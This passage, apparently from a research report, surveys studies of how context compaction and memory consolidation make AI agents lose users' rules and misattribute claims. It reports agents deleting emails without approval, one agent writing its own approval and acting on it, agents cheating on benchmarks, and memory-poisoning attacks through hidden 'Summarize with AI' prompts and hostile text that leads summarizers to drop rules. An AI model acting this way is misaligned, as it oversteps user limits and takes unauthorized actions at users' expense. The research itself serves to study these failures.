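Wang and colleagues tested whether compaction could cause such an incident. They gave OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 emails, asked for deletion suggestions, and told it not to act until the user said so. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it using OpenClaw's summarizer prompt. A scripted user then wrote "Keep going" or something similar, and never approved a deletion. The researchers made 20 summaries and continued from each one five times, with different wording.

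The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had left out the rule. Only a quarter of the summaries kept the rule. The agent deleted emails in about 37% of sessions without the rule and 8% of sessions with it. In one printed example, the summary also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam. An agent that reads such a summary has a false record of what the user asked for and cannot tell that anything is missing.

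Repeating the rule in the first message after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions to 13. In one of these, the agent wrote its own approval and then acted on it, much like the Claude Code sessions where the agent answered its own questions. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool in the same reply.

### A rule before and after one compaction

The inbox experiment used one model and one rule, while *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models on nine tasks. Each task is a simulated office session in which an early message states a rule, such as no email to outside addresses or no purchase above $100, and routine work follows. The agent then receives a request it can fulfil only by breaking the rule. It answers with a single tool call, and a program checks whether that call breaks the rule.

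Every model attempted every task three times under each of seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the agent broke the rule under three of those conditions, with 27 episodes per model in each.

| Model | Rule never given | Rule in the full history | After one compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37 | 0 | 59 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48 | 0 | 59 |
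| GPT-5.4 mini | 56 | 0 | 41 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 0 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 0 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 47 | 0 | 30 |

DeepSeek and Kimi broke the rule more often after compaction than when nobody had given it to them. Chen suggests that the summary makes the pending task look normal while leaving out the rule against it. The samples are small, though. DeepSeek broke the rule 16 times after compaction and 10 times when it had never been given the rule.

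To check whether the missing rule caused the violations, Chen had another model judge whether the rule was still present in 405 compacted contexts from five of the models. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where it had survived and in 38% of the 315 where it had not. In some of these episodes, hostile text in the material the agent read encouraged the summarizer to leave the rule out, which an attacker can do deliberately. Chen also directly edited the summaries given to GLM-5.1. The agent broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary lacked it and never when it was put back.

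In the inbox experiment, by contrast, the agent sometimes deleted emails while the rule was still visible in its context. Chen's agents had one chance to break a rule, while Wang and colleagues' agents worked through hundreds of emails and could break one at every step. The agent in the contract task also has a new chance at every step.

The effect of compaction depended strongly on how the rule reached the model. Chen gave three models the same rules through different channels on five of the tasks. Compaction caused no rise in violations when the rule was in the system message, which the software preserved. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the rule came from the user, 45 when it came from a memory entry and 33 when it came from a tool's output. Most people who use an agent can't edit its system message, so the limits they set arrive in user messages, where violations rose the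 most.

Compaction increased violations less for rules that models tend to follow anyway. Violations rose by an average of 6 points on the four tasks that involved obvious dangers, such as disclosing a social security number, and by 50 points on the five that involved arbitrary company policies. The $100 purchase limit, the closest match to the user's $48,000 cap, is one of those policies, and violations of it rose by 43 points. A model could not have learned in training that $52,000 is too much for this renewal.

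### What decides whether a statement survives

The model that writes the summary can be different from the model that acts on it. Chen tested every pairing of three summarizers and three agents on the five company policies, with 15 episodes for each pair. The table gives the percentage of episodes with a violation.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
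| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

GLM almost never broke the rule when it worked from its own summaries, but it did so in more than half of the episodes when it worked from DeepSeek's or Claude's. Chen concludes that the summarizer, not the agent, causes the failure. The first row only partly supports this, because Claude broke the rule about a third as often as DeepSeek when both read DeepSeek's summaries. Still, replacing the summarizer with GLM helped every agent, and a developer can do that without changing the agent.

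Shorter summaries lose more rules. As Chen tightened the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. For DeepSeek, violations rose from 20% to 65%. The main experiment also used a tight limit, so its 30% figure applies to aggressive compaction. Repeated summarization has a similar effect, with violations reaching 78% after four rounds.

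Wang and colleagues added one of 15 rules to long histories of chat, tool use and web research, and the summarizing methods they tested kept the rule 17% of the time on average. That figure includes two methods that don't write summaries and kept almost nothing. For the methods that do, the rule's position had a large effect. With gpt-oss-120b as summarizer and histories of tool use, a rule in the first message survived 36% of the time, one in the middle 57%, and one in the last message 80%. Halving the length of the history raised the first figure to 59% and left the last almost unchanged. The researchers attribute this to the rule's distance from the request for a summary, which comes at the end of the text.

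Changing the rule's wording helped less. Calling the rule important raised its survival rate from 24% to 38% in the same setting, and adding that it held for the whole session didn't help further. Stating the rule in ten messages instead of one also helped, but the benefit stopped growing beyond about 30 repetitions, and few users would repeat themselves even ten times.

### Why benchmark scores can stay the same

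Salle and colleagues tested whether compaction harms frontier models on long, realistic jobs. They ran four models in OpenCode on three benchmarks, in which agents reproduce research papers, rebuild existing programs from scratch, or train small language models. They set OpenCode to compact at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4's runs had about 15 compactions each at the lowest threshold and two at the highest.

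The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which can each read about a million tokens, barely changed with the compaction threshold. Gemini 3.1 Pro compacted too rarely to test the effect. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token limit, scored 0.38 on reproducing papers at the lowest threshold, compared with about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens and above. The study covers only a few tasks from each benchmark, with two runs per setting, and the model-training results varied too much to show whether there was an effect.

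However, the summaries often omitted the user's rules, even though the summarizing prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. In the program-rebuilding tasks, the first message forbids the agent to copy the original program or use the internet, and requires it to write its own version. The first summary omitted about one of these three rules on average, the tenth about two, and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary starts from the previous one, so an omitted rule does not return. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted all three rules in 80% of its summaries, while Claude Opus 4.6 never omitted all three.

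Some agents also cheated, but they began before the first compaction, so the loss of the rules can't have started the cheating. An agent already breaking a rule may have little reason to restate it in a summary, in which case the cheating would cause the omission.

The researchers then examined 44 real Claude Code sessions. A model extracted 269 constraints users had stated before a compaction, and another pass checked each against the resulting summary. The summaries kept 81% of the constraints. They lost only 6% of the statements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of the statements about what to leave alone. A judge from a different company put the overall loss at 24.5% instead of 19%.

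Only three of the 269 constraints were contradicted outright in the summary, so compaction in these sessions dropped constraints far more often than it replaced them. But a dropped constraint can be replaced later. If the summary omits the user's spending cap, for example, the agent may adopt one from the next email that mentions a budget.

Benchmark scores can stay steady even when an agent loses the user's rules, because the benchmarks measure finished work. An agent that forgets which part of a program it was writing can read its own files and continue. An instruction such as "don't touch the login code" exists only in the conversation, and the program can pass all its tests even if the agent violates that instruction. In the contract task, an agent that forgets the vendor's $52,000 figure can reopen the email, but none of the 200 documents contains the user's $48,000 figure. A benchmark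 that checked only whether the agent had renewed the contract would give it full marks even if it signed at the wrong price.

The studies also differ in how much they compress. Chen forced short summaries. Wang and colleagues mostly used open models as summarizers, and they inserted the same 15 rules, such as a preference for metric units, into every history whatever its topic. The Claude Code users had set their limits for the work at hand, so the limits were more relevant to the summaries. That may explain part of the gap between the 17% and 81% survival rates. Relevance alone isn't enough, because Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints from real bug reports in the histories of agents working on those bugs, and no summarizer kept more than 29%.

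### Losing track of recent steps

Compaction can hurt an agent's performance even when the agent can look things up again. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, studied 147 tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that an agent can query any number of times. MiniMax-M3 acted as both agent and summarizer, with a procedure adapted from OpenClaw. As the space for context shrank, the success rate fell and the agent became less consistent, more often solving a task in only one of two attempts.

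Deleting the oldest text worked as well as summarizing it, except at the smallest size, where the success rate was 73% with summaries and 42% with deletion. Min and colleagues think deletion does well because it leaves the latest actions and results intact, so the agent can still track its progress.

In one experiment, researchers restored the apps to the same state at each of 590 points where compaction had occurred, then let the agent continue with and without the summary. With the summary, the agent's first action failed about 11 more times per 100 attempts, and the agent repeated earlier calls more often. In a separate test at the end of a task, with the smallest context, the agent correctly stopped in 45% of samples with a summary and 67% with the full history.

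Recent events also had less influence on the agent once they were in a summary. Min and colleagues compared the agent's likely next actions with those it would choose from the full history, on a scale where zero means no difference. The gap was 0.15 when the software kept the newest text word for word, 0.23 when it summarized that text, and 0.29 when it left the text out. By that measure, summarizing removed more than half of the newest text's influence. If the user raises the cap to $50,000 shortly before a compaction, the correction may be in the summary and still have less influence than it did in the user's own message. However, the study tested the results of app calls, not messages from users.

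These contexts held at most 16,000 tokens, compared with 160,000 or more in the coding benchmarks, so the size of the effect may not be the same in frontier agents. How much the kind of error matters depends on the job. In the contract task, reopening an email does no harm, but an agent that forgets whether it already replied to the vendor could send a second, different offer.

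## What happens when facts are saved to memory for later sessions?

Compaction helps an agent finish one session, but the agent needs a memory store to carry a fact into the next. Much memory software uses a model to select what to store. The software sends the model the conversation and a prompt to extract whatever will be useful later, and the model returns a list of short entries. This rewriting step is called consolidation.

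An agent is less likely to catch a mistake in a saved memory entry than in a compaction summary. It reads the summary while continuing the same task, alongside recent messages that can reveal the mistake, but it may read a memory entry weeks later, without those messages, during an unrelated task.

### One sentence from conversation to action

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, follow one sentence through this process at an airline's help desk. A customer asks about the cancellation policy for a reservation made that day. The agent looks up the policy, and the tool's output includes an unrelated remark that, according to a third-party report, the customer's home city is Asterhaven, an invented place. The customer never mentions a home city.

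When the researchers asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract the lasting information from this conversation, it wrote "The user's home city is Asterhaven." The city was correctly copied, but the entry omitted that it came from a third party's report. In a later session, the customer makes a request that depends on the home city without naming it, so the agent has to take the city from memory. If it uses Asterhaven, it acts for the customer based on a third party's claim. The agent can't tell this from the entry, because the model could have written the same sentence if the customer had said "My home city is Asterhaven."

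Zhan and colleagues call this authority collapse, and it can happen even when the claim is true. The customer may live in Asterhaven but hasn't told the airline so, and the airline may have a rule that only customers can change their own details.

### The same claim from two sources

To measure how often this happens, Zhan and colleagues built AuthMem-Bench, a set of 350 pairs of conversations in which the two conversations differ only in who makes one claim. The user states the claim in one conversation, while in the other it comes from a tool's output or from the assistant and the user never adopts it. They made the pairs by inserting seven kinds of claim into 50 customer-service conversations from existing datasets.

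Seven models then consolidated every conversation into memory entries, using seven different prompts. Five came from four memory products for agents (Mem0, LangMem, Graphiti and Letta), and Zhan and colleagues wrote the other two. Another model judged whether each entry had gained authority, meaning that it presented someone else's claim as the user's own fact, preference or decision, or as a standing rule.

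This happened in 48 of the 49 combinations of model and prompt. On average, the models gave the claim too much authority in 17.8% of the conversations where it came from someone other than the user. The rate ranged from 5.2% for GPT-5.5 to 30.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 7.6% to 24.0% across the prompts. The choice of model accounted for about 63% of the variation among the 49 combinations and the choice of prompt for about 21%. Two other models rechecked 8,686 of the judgments, and taking the majority verdict raised the average only to 18.0%.

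The table gives the results for each kind of claim, as percentages of all the conversations of that kind.

| Claim | Saved when someone else made it | Saved with too much authority | Saved when the user made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact about the user, from a third party | 55 | 39 | 84 |
| Procedure from an outside source | 40 | 34 | 81 |
| Operational detail nobody endorsed | 21 | 17 | 34 |
| Claim pieced together from the user and a tool | 19 | 16 | 33 |
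| Standing choice proposed by the assistant | 27 | 13 | 95 |
| Preference suggested by an outsider | 16 | 3 | 86 |
| Option reported or recommended by a tool | 3 | 2 | 18 |

The vendor's three-year term is most like the options in the last row. The risk there looks tiny because the models saved only 84 of the 2,450 options, but 59 of those 84 entries presented the option as the user's choice. A model would probably save the vendor's term more often than the benchmark options, because the length of the term is central to the contract task.

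The last column shows how often the models failed to save the user's own statements. When the user explicitly chose an option, the models saved the choice only 18% of the time, and they saved about a third of the operational details the user supplied. The prompts call for lasting information, and some include instructions to skip one-off details. A model could easily treat a $48,000 cap on a single renewal as a one-off detail.

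### Low rates and empty memories

A model can avoid giving a claim too much authority by not saving it at all. The rate is the product of two others:

share saved with too much authority = share saved × share of saved claims that gained authority

On average across combinations of model and prompt, the models saved 26.0% of the claims that came from someone else and gave 68.5% of those saved claims too much authority. As a result, 17.8% of all the claims were saved with too much authority, 8.2% were saved with the source or the doubt intact, and 74% were left out. The only combination with a perfect score, GPT-5.5 with an older Mem0 prompt, saved none of the 350 claims.

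Zhan and colleagues tested this by marking the claim in each conversation and telling the model to store it, without revealing whether the user had authorized it. With their plainest prompt, this raised the share of claims saved from 25% to 84%, and the share saved with too much authority from 21.6% to 55.8%. GPT-5.5, which had looked safest, went from 24 such entries to 157, out of 350.

They then added an instruction to record who had made each claim and whether the user had endorsed it. The models saved almost as many claims as before, but the share with too much authority fell to 9.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 197 such entries to two, so it could evidently tell the sources apart but hadn't recorded them because the prompt didn't ask it to. GPT-5.4 mini still wrote 104, so a developer who uses a small model for consolidation to save money can't rely on the instruction alone.

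### Acting on an entry with no source

A memory entry that has lost its source does harm only if an agent acts on it. Zhan and colleagues gave seven models one such entry and a request that left out the detail it contained. The agents took the same action in 50.3% of cases where the claim had come from someone else, making the action unauthorized, and in 49.4% of cases where it had come from the user, making the action authorized. They never took the action without the entry.

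The two rates are nearly equal because the entry has the same wording in both versions of the test, so the agents could not tell them apart. The scoring required the exact tool with every detail correct, and the agents also failed about half of the actions that the user had authorized, so the 50% rate does not mean that they were suspicious half the time.

In a second test, Gemini 3.1 Pro both wrote the memory entries and later acted on them. It saved 139 of the 350 claims that came from someone else and took the unauthorized action on 59 of those it saved, or 16.9% of the 350. Attaching a source label to each entry eliminated the unauthorized actions in this test.

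These figures describe the products' prompts more than the products themselves. Zhan and colleagues adapted the prompts to a common format with at most 16 entries per conversation and gave the agent every saved entry, whereas real software searches the store and may miss the relevant one. They ran each case only once, at a setting that makes a model's answers as repeatable as possible.

### Casual remarks and confident entries

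*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested Mem0 and LangMem directly. In one example, a user complains that the coffee machine is broken and adds, "Alice made admin last Friday, anyway talk soon." Mem0 stores "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026." In a later session, an agent uses this entry to decide which systems Alice may use, although she is actually a viewer, the lowest of four access levels.

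Both products turned all ten planted remarks into plain statements of Alice's access level, while a comparison store that kept every message word for word did this with none. The contrast is weaker than it looks because of how Kwon scored the entries. A remark counted as flattened if the entry contained no word crediting it to someone, such as "said" or "noted". The comparison store put "user:" in front of every message, which counted as credit, so it could hardly fail. Most of the remarks also expressed no doubt for the products to remove. The sentence in the main test ended "so her clearance is admin now", which is as firm as anything the products stored.

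A smaller test of Zep, a memory service that stores facts as a network of linked items, used remarks that did express doubt. Zep did not record any of the 12 people described as "probably" administrators as definitely being one. But it stored the promotion as fact for 11 of the 12 people whose promotion was a rumour. It also left out who made each of the 12 claims that the user had credited to someone. Zep kept the original messages too, but an agent that retrieved only the stored facts would not receive them.

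Kwon then measured how much the wording matters by placing differently worded versions of the false claim directly in an agent's memory. When the memory read "Alice's clearance is admin", all five models granted every request that an administrator could make. Crediting the claim to a user made a clear difference only to Claude Haiku 4.5, and crediting it to an invented "system of record" made none to any model. The word "probably" stopped the two Claude models from granting any of the requests and cut the other three models' rate to half or less. "Reportedly" had no effect on four of the five.

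The same pattern appeared in a test closer to the contract task, in which an agent approved or refused expenses using a remembered budget that was too high. The agent overspent just as often whether the entry credited the figure to a user, to a system of record, or to no source. Describing the figure as "probably" right made a large difference only for Claude Haiku 4.5. An entry such as "the budget is probably around $52,000" would therefore not keep most of these models within the user's $48,000 cap.

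In Kwon's tests, all five models wrongly granted 81% of requests after the plain claim about Alice, and all five overspent on 38% of expenses. The models scored the same because each one accepted the false value every time, and the test's design fixed in advance the share of requests that value would cover. The percentages therefore can't be used to compare models or to estimate how often real agents make the mistake. Kwon built every scenario alone and by hand, most with only a few dozen decisions, and acknowledges that they don't show how common the problem is in practice.

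Kwon changed the consolidation prompt so that it told the model to preserve any doubt or attribution the user expressed when writing entries. Wrongly granted requests fell from 45% to 10%, and the model still recorded every claim. Firm statements from the user stayed firm, so the agent could still act on them.

### A fact that went out of date

A memory entry can also mislead an agent when nobody has made a false claim. Kwon wrote conversations in which someone mentions early on that Alice has become an administrator, and the discussion then moves to other matters. In some of them, someone later reports that Alice has lost the promotion. In those cases, both products recorded Alice as a viewer or the promotion as cancelled, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as the agent, did not wrongly grant any of the 16 requests.

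In the other four conversations, the promotion ended after the session, so Mem0 and LangMem never received the correction and kept the promotion in memory. The agent wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests when it read Mem0's entries and 12 of 16 when it read LangMem's. Mem0 had recorded an approximate date for the promotion, but LangMem had written "Alice was promoted to admin last week", which becomes false once another week passes.

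The contract task could go wrong in the same way. The user sets the cap at $48,000, the agent saves it, and a month later the finance department cuts the budget to $40,000 without the agent knowing. The entry is still an accurate record of what the user said, and it correctly lists the user as the source. Only its age suggests that the cap may be out of date, and storing the date helps only if the agent checks whether old limits still apply.

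### Which signs of doubt survive

If consolidation tends to remove doubt, a different way of writing the doubt down might protect it. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, compared two formats for the same claim. Applied to a vendor's remark, they would look like this:

- In brackets: "The cap is rising to $52,000 (per the vendor; unconfirmed)."
- In labelled fields: "The cap is rising to $52,000. SOURCE: the vendor. CERTAINTY: unconfirmed."

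Kwon wrote 60 claims in both formats, mixed each with seven unrelated notes, and had a model compress all eight into either 25 or 12 words. The same model, run again without being told the original format, judged whether the doubt had survived. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the doubt survived in 30% of the labelled versions and 14% of the bracketed ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56% and 41%.

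At 25 words, Haiku stored 28% of the bracketed claims and 11% of the labelled claims as plain fact. It left out about half of the claims in each format. Leaving out the vendor's claim about the cap is safer for the user than storing it as fact.

An earlier version of the experiment, with ten claims about office work, had shown no reliable difference. After seeing the result with 60 claims, Kwon wrote 60 more and published a prediction before testing them on Haiku. The gap was again about 16 percentage points. The labelled format did better on 38 claims and worse on one.

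Kwon then tested which part of the format mattered. Labels helped both models, but making the note longer helped neither. Stating the doubt in a full sentence helped Haiku about as much as labels did and did nothing for Sonnet. A developer would therefore have to test a format on the model that will do the consolidating.

The labelled format failed most often when sources disagreed. In one claim, the sales team named the Helsinki office as responsible for a client while the account plan listed Berlin, and a single source field couldn't hold both cleanly. The contract's expiry date is the same kind of claim, since the user and the signed copy give different dates. The format's benefit was also small when the model had more room. Claude models did all the scoring, apart from a check with a word-matching program and 50 judgments that Kwon made by hand.

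### Entries built from several remarks

Many real memory entries combine several remarks. Liu and Zhao (2026) argue in *Memory Is a Derivation* that an entry should count as reliable only if all of it follows from the conversation. For example, the entry "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" needs support for the move, the job, and the claim that the job caused the move.

In one example from a public dataset, a woman said she hoped to set up a sports academy and, elsewhere in the conversation, described her friends as supportive. The model wrote that she was building the academy and that her friends supported it. Both claims have some basis in the conversation, but she had not started, and she never connected her friends to the academy.

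The false record of the three-year term could arise in the same way. The user wants to spend less, and the vendor writes that a three-year term costs less per year. A model that combines the two may write "User wants a three-year term to reduce costs". Someone checking this entry against the history would find the user's wish to save money and the vendor's offer, and could easily miss that the user never chose the term.

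Liu and Zhao examined 400 memory entries that models had written from long conversations, along with the passages the models cited as support. The cited passages were insufficient for 42.5% of the entries from one dataset and 51% from the other. The researchers found support for about 60% of those entries elsewhere in the earlier conversation, which left 17% to 21% of all entries without adequate support. An entry's citation is therefore an incomplete guide to where the entry came from, and a program that rejected every poorly cited entry would discard many valid ones. Models made most of the judgments, but people agreed with 96% of the sample they checked.

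Software could check each entry before saving it. Liu and Zhao tested this with three open models and several methods, and the checkers let through 59% to 89% of the unsupported entries. Giving the checkers more of the conversation helped them keep valid entries but didn't reliably help them reject unsupported ones. In a separate test with Qwen, when the evidence for an entry was spread over several passages, the simplest check caught only 9% of the unsupported entries.

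More detailed checks could cause checkers to reject more valid entries. When the checkers also had to confirm four additional details, all of them true, Gemma's acceptance of valid entries fell from 93% to 3% and Llama's from 97% to 36%, while Qwen's hardly changed. A cautious checker could reject the user's real cap because it had too many correct details to confirm.

Some memory systems also change saved entries by merging and rewriting them. Liu and Zhao followed entries through four rounds of this process. By the fourth, 78% of Gemma's entries and 93% of Qwen's had changed in whether they described something as planned, uncertain or real, up from 16% and 12% after the first extraction. Other conditions varied between rounds, so repeated rewriting may not explain the whole increase. But an entry that began as "user is considering a three-year term" could end up recording a decision without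 any new message from the user.

### Companies that want to be remembered

Outside parties can exploit memory consolidation to get their own preferences saved as the user's. *Is it my preference?* (Bu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) showed this with five memory systems and six models.

Companies have already tried to influence what assistants remember. In February, Microsoft (2026) described websites whose "Summarize with AI" buttons contain hidden instructions. Clicking one opens the user's AI assistant with a prefilled prompt that asks for a summary of the page and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. According to Search Engine Journal's news report *Microsoft*, the researchers found them by examining links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic.

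The counts cover attempts, and an instruction affects later recommendations only if the assistant saves it. If the vendor's website had such a button and the user clicked it, the agent might favour the vendor at the next renewal, and the user would not know why. The pre-filled prompt also carries the user's role tag, as pasted text does, so the tag would not show that the prompt came from the vendor.

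## What do benchmarks of long contexts and memory measure?

Developers usually judge an agent's memory by its scores on public benchmarks. Depending on the test, designers vary the length of the text, the position of the answer, the number of similar wrong answers, whether a fact changes, or who supplied it. The contract task depends most on who supplied a fact, which the popular benchmarks vary least.

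### Length, position and similar wrong answers

In the needle-in-a-haystack test, which Gregory Kamradt published in 2023, a model has to find one short statement in a long, unrelated document. The statement looks out of place, so the model doesn't have to distinguish it from similar ones. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that the contract agent could find the user's $48,000 cap among other prices for the same renewal.

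*Lost in the Middle*, by Liu, Lin and colleagues, tested how well models answered a question when the one document containing the answer appeared at different positions among other documents. Models did best when it came first or last and worst when it was in the middle. The user's opening message is therefore well placed, but if the user raises the cap on the second day, the correction will end up in the middle.

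Later tests surrounded the answer with near-copies. In MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution), a user asks an assistant for many pieces of writing in one long chat and repeats some requests, such as one for a poem about tapirs. The model then has to reproduce one of those poems, for example the second. All the poems come from the assistant, so the model has to use their order to identify the right one.

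*Context Rot*, a 2025 report from the database company Chroma, tested 18 models and found that they became less reliable as their input grew longer, even when the task stayed the same. Passages that resembled the answer but were wrong made the problem worse.

### Questions about long conversations

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests memory with 500 questions about past chats between a user and an assistant. The chat histories are about 115,000 or about 1.5 million tokens long. Users mention facts in passing. For example, someone asking for help with car insurance may say that they bought a car last month, and a question weeks later may depend on the purchase date.

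In 2024, GPT-4o answered 87% of the questions correctly when it saw only the relevant chats and 61% when it had to read the whole shorter history. On 97 questions with much shorter histories, ChatGPT using its own memory with GPT-4o got 58% right, while GPT-4o reading the full text got 92%. ChatGPT tended to overwrite important information as the conversation went on.

Length matters much less on this test now. *MemStrata* (Yadav, 2026) tested Qwen 3.8 27B, an open model, in October 2026. The model answered 464 questions correctly from the whole shorter history and 463 from excerpts of at most 24,000 tokens selected by Yadav's memory software. Given the same excerpts, GLM 5.3 flash answered 462 correctly and Muse Spark 1.3 answered 449. The table gives Qwen's correct answers from excerpts, by type of question.

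| What the question tests | Questions | From 115,000 tokens | From 1.5 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something the user said | 70 | 66 | 67 |
| Something the assistant said | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Use of a preference | 30 | 26 | 21 |
| Combining several chats | 133 | 117 | 102 |
| A fact that changed | 78 | 74 | 71 |
| Dates and order | 133 | 124 | 110 |
| All | 500 | 463 | 427 |

Yadav sells the software and used these questions while developing it, and GPT-5.5 did the grading. The scores are also too close together to rank the models, since repeating identical requests changed 1.5% to 2.3% of the verdicts.

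A system can do well on the tests in the first two rows without knowing who said what, although both seem to measure that. Wu and colleagues filled the histories with chats chosen to avoid conflicts with the answer, so another speaker seldom gives a competing answer. All four memory set-ups that Yadav compared correctly answered all 56 questions about what the assistant had said, including one that got only 77% of the whole test right.

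Thirty of LongMemEval's 500 questions ask about something the user never mentioned, so the right reply is that the assistant doesn't know. Qwen got 28 of these right. The questions test whether a system invents a user's statement, but not whether it attributes a retrieved statement to the user. Suppose the contract user had set no cap and a vendor's email referred to "your budget of $52,000". An agent asked for the user's limit should answer that the user hasn't given one. LongMemEval contains no retrieved documents that could mislead the agent into answering $52,000.

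LoCoMo, another widely used benchmark, consists of conversations between two people rather than between a user and an assistant. The version that most researchers now use has ten dialogues and 1,540 questions. Of the questions, 841 need one fact, 282 combine several, 321 concern time, and 96 draw on general knowledge as well as the dialogue. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with the question "How many screenplays has Joanna written?" The speakers mention the screenplays at different stages, so a system may count one of them twice.

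Researchers often leave out LoCoMo's fifth category, the adversarial questions, which the conversation doesn't answer. Those questions would show whether a system credits a speaker with something they never said.

LoCoMo scores also depend heavily on how answers are marked. Qwen's answers scored 78% when GPT-5.5 compared them with the benchmark's reference answers. The same answers scored 91% when GPT-5.5 checked them against the full conversation, which showed that some reference answers were incomplete. Checking against the conversation also caught errors that the first marking had missed. Yadav reviewed 30 answers from another memory system, Zep, that had passed the first marking and failed the second. In 25 of them, Zep had added a detail that nobody in the conversation had given, most often an exact date where the speaker had said only "last week".

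### Contradictions within a conversation

*Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) introduces BEAM, which has longer conversations and a wider range of questions. It contains 100 conversations of 100,000 to 10 million tokens, on subjects from coding to estate planning, with 2,000 questions on ten abilities. One of these is resolving contradictions. In the contract task, the user might say at one point that they have bought from the rival and at another that they never have, and the question might be whether they ever did. A good answer would point out the conflict.

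In 2025, no model scored above 0.06 out of 1 on contradictions, with or without a memory system. In October 2026, Qwen 3.8 27B with Yadav's software scored 0.79 on contradictions, 0.73 on updated facts and 0.58 on questions that it should have declined to answer. These figures come from the conversations of about a million tokens, with 30 questions per type, so each is a rough estimate.

The contradictions are between statements made in the chat. An agent that notices when a user has given two contradictory answers may still fail to notice when one of the answers came from an email.

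### Facts that change over time

Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025), in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, introduced MemoryAgentBench. Its 2,071 questions test retrieving details, learning from examples, understanding a long text as a whole, and selective forgetting. For the forgetting questions, the agent reads a long list of numbered facts in which a false version of a true fact appears later, and it must treat the later version as correct. A simple question is "Which country was tool A created in?" A harder one links two facts, such as "What is the location of death of the spouse of person B?"

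The best system in the main comparison, GPT-5 mini reading the whole text, got 78% of the simple questions right and 28% of the linked ones. Longer lists made the linked questions much harder. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 80% correctly with a 6,000-token list and 14% with a 32,000-token list.

A program could settle every conflict in this test while ignoring sources. The instructions tell agents that newer facts have larger numbers, and *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) points out that choosing the largest number is always correct if the program has extracted the facts accurately. This rule would let the vendor's price replace the user's cap, as would SleepGate, the method that suppresses older entries.

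Some scoring methods make the simple questions even easier. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) reports 100 out of 100 on them at both 6,000 and 32,000 tokens, but 28 and 17 on the linked questions. It gave a system credit if the right answer's text appeared in the system's top ten search results, even if the old answer appeared there too.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured how much outdated facts left in memory matter, using 892 real facts that changed over time, with dates from Wikidata. For example, the memory might hold "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and, from a later year, "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies". The agent is then asked which team the cyclist rides for now. Both entries match the question about equally well, and on such questions an ordinary similarity search ranked an outdated entry first 53% of the time.

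Sorting the top two results by date put the current entry first for 93% of the questions, but an outdated entry still appeared among the first five results for 97%. To see whether this affected the answers, Murshed compared two memory systems that returned the same first result for every question, one that had deleted the outdated entries and one that had kept them. When the results carried no dates, the two models that read them were 30 and 66 percentage points less accurate with the outdated entries present.

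To delete an old entry, the software must recognize that a new one concerns the same fact. Matching full names worked for 97% of the questions, but only 17% when later entries used short forms, such as a surname alone. All of StaleBench's facts come from a single source, so it doesn't test for the opposite mistake, in which the software takes the vendor's "your budget" for a new version of the user's cap.

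### Combining a user's situation with documents

*ColaBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) has 349 tasks about ten invented people, with 13,033 documents on health and daily life. The agent needs both the user's own statements and outside documents. In one task, the user asks whether they qualify for a grant that gives carers a break. Earlier, the user mentioned living alone while planning meals, and in another conversation they mentioned caring for a relative with Alzheimer's disease. The agent has to find the rule that the relative must live with the applicant and see that the user doesn't meet it.

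Mem0 with an ordinary document search reached 80% accuracy, and a method that linked the user's memories to related documents reached 86%. The improvement was larger on tasks that needed several facts about the user. Some of the remaining errors came from agents assuming things about the user that the user had never said, and the contract agent could create the same kind of false record.

In the carer task, the user supplies the circumstances and the document supplies the rule, so the two aren't alternative answers to the same question. An agent that had both could solve the task without recording where each came from.

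### Remembering how to work with a user

Tao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *DyadMem* that an agent must remember how to work with a particular user as well as facts about that user. Their benchmark has 61,210 questions on 3,065 series of conversations. Its memory types include the agent's role, procedures it has agreed with the user, and limits on its behaviour. The contract user's rule against signing without approval would count as a limit on behaviour.

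The researchers measured the stages of memory separately. The table's first column gives the share of the important information in a conversation that each model saved. The second gives the share of questions the model answered correctly when it was given the right entries, and the third gives the share it answered correctly using only the memory it had built itself.

| Model | Information saved | Right entries supplied | Its own memory |
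|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13% | 96% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 | 19% | 95% | 75% |
| GLM-5.2 | 17% | 94% | 71% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 16% | 93% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24% | 85% | 42% |

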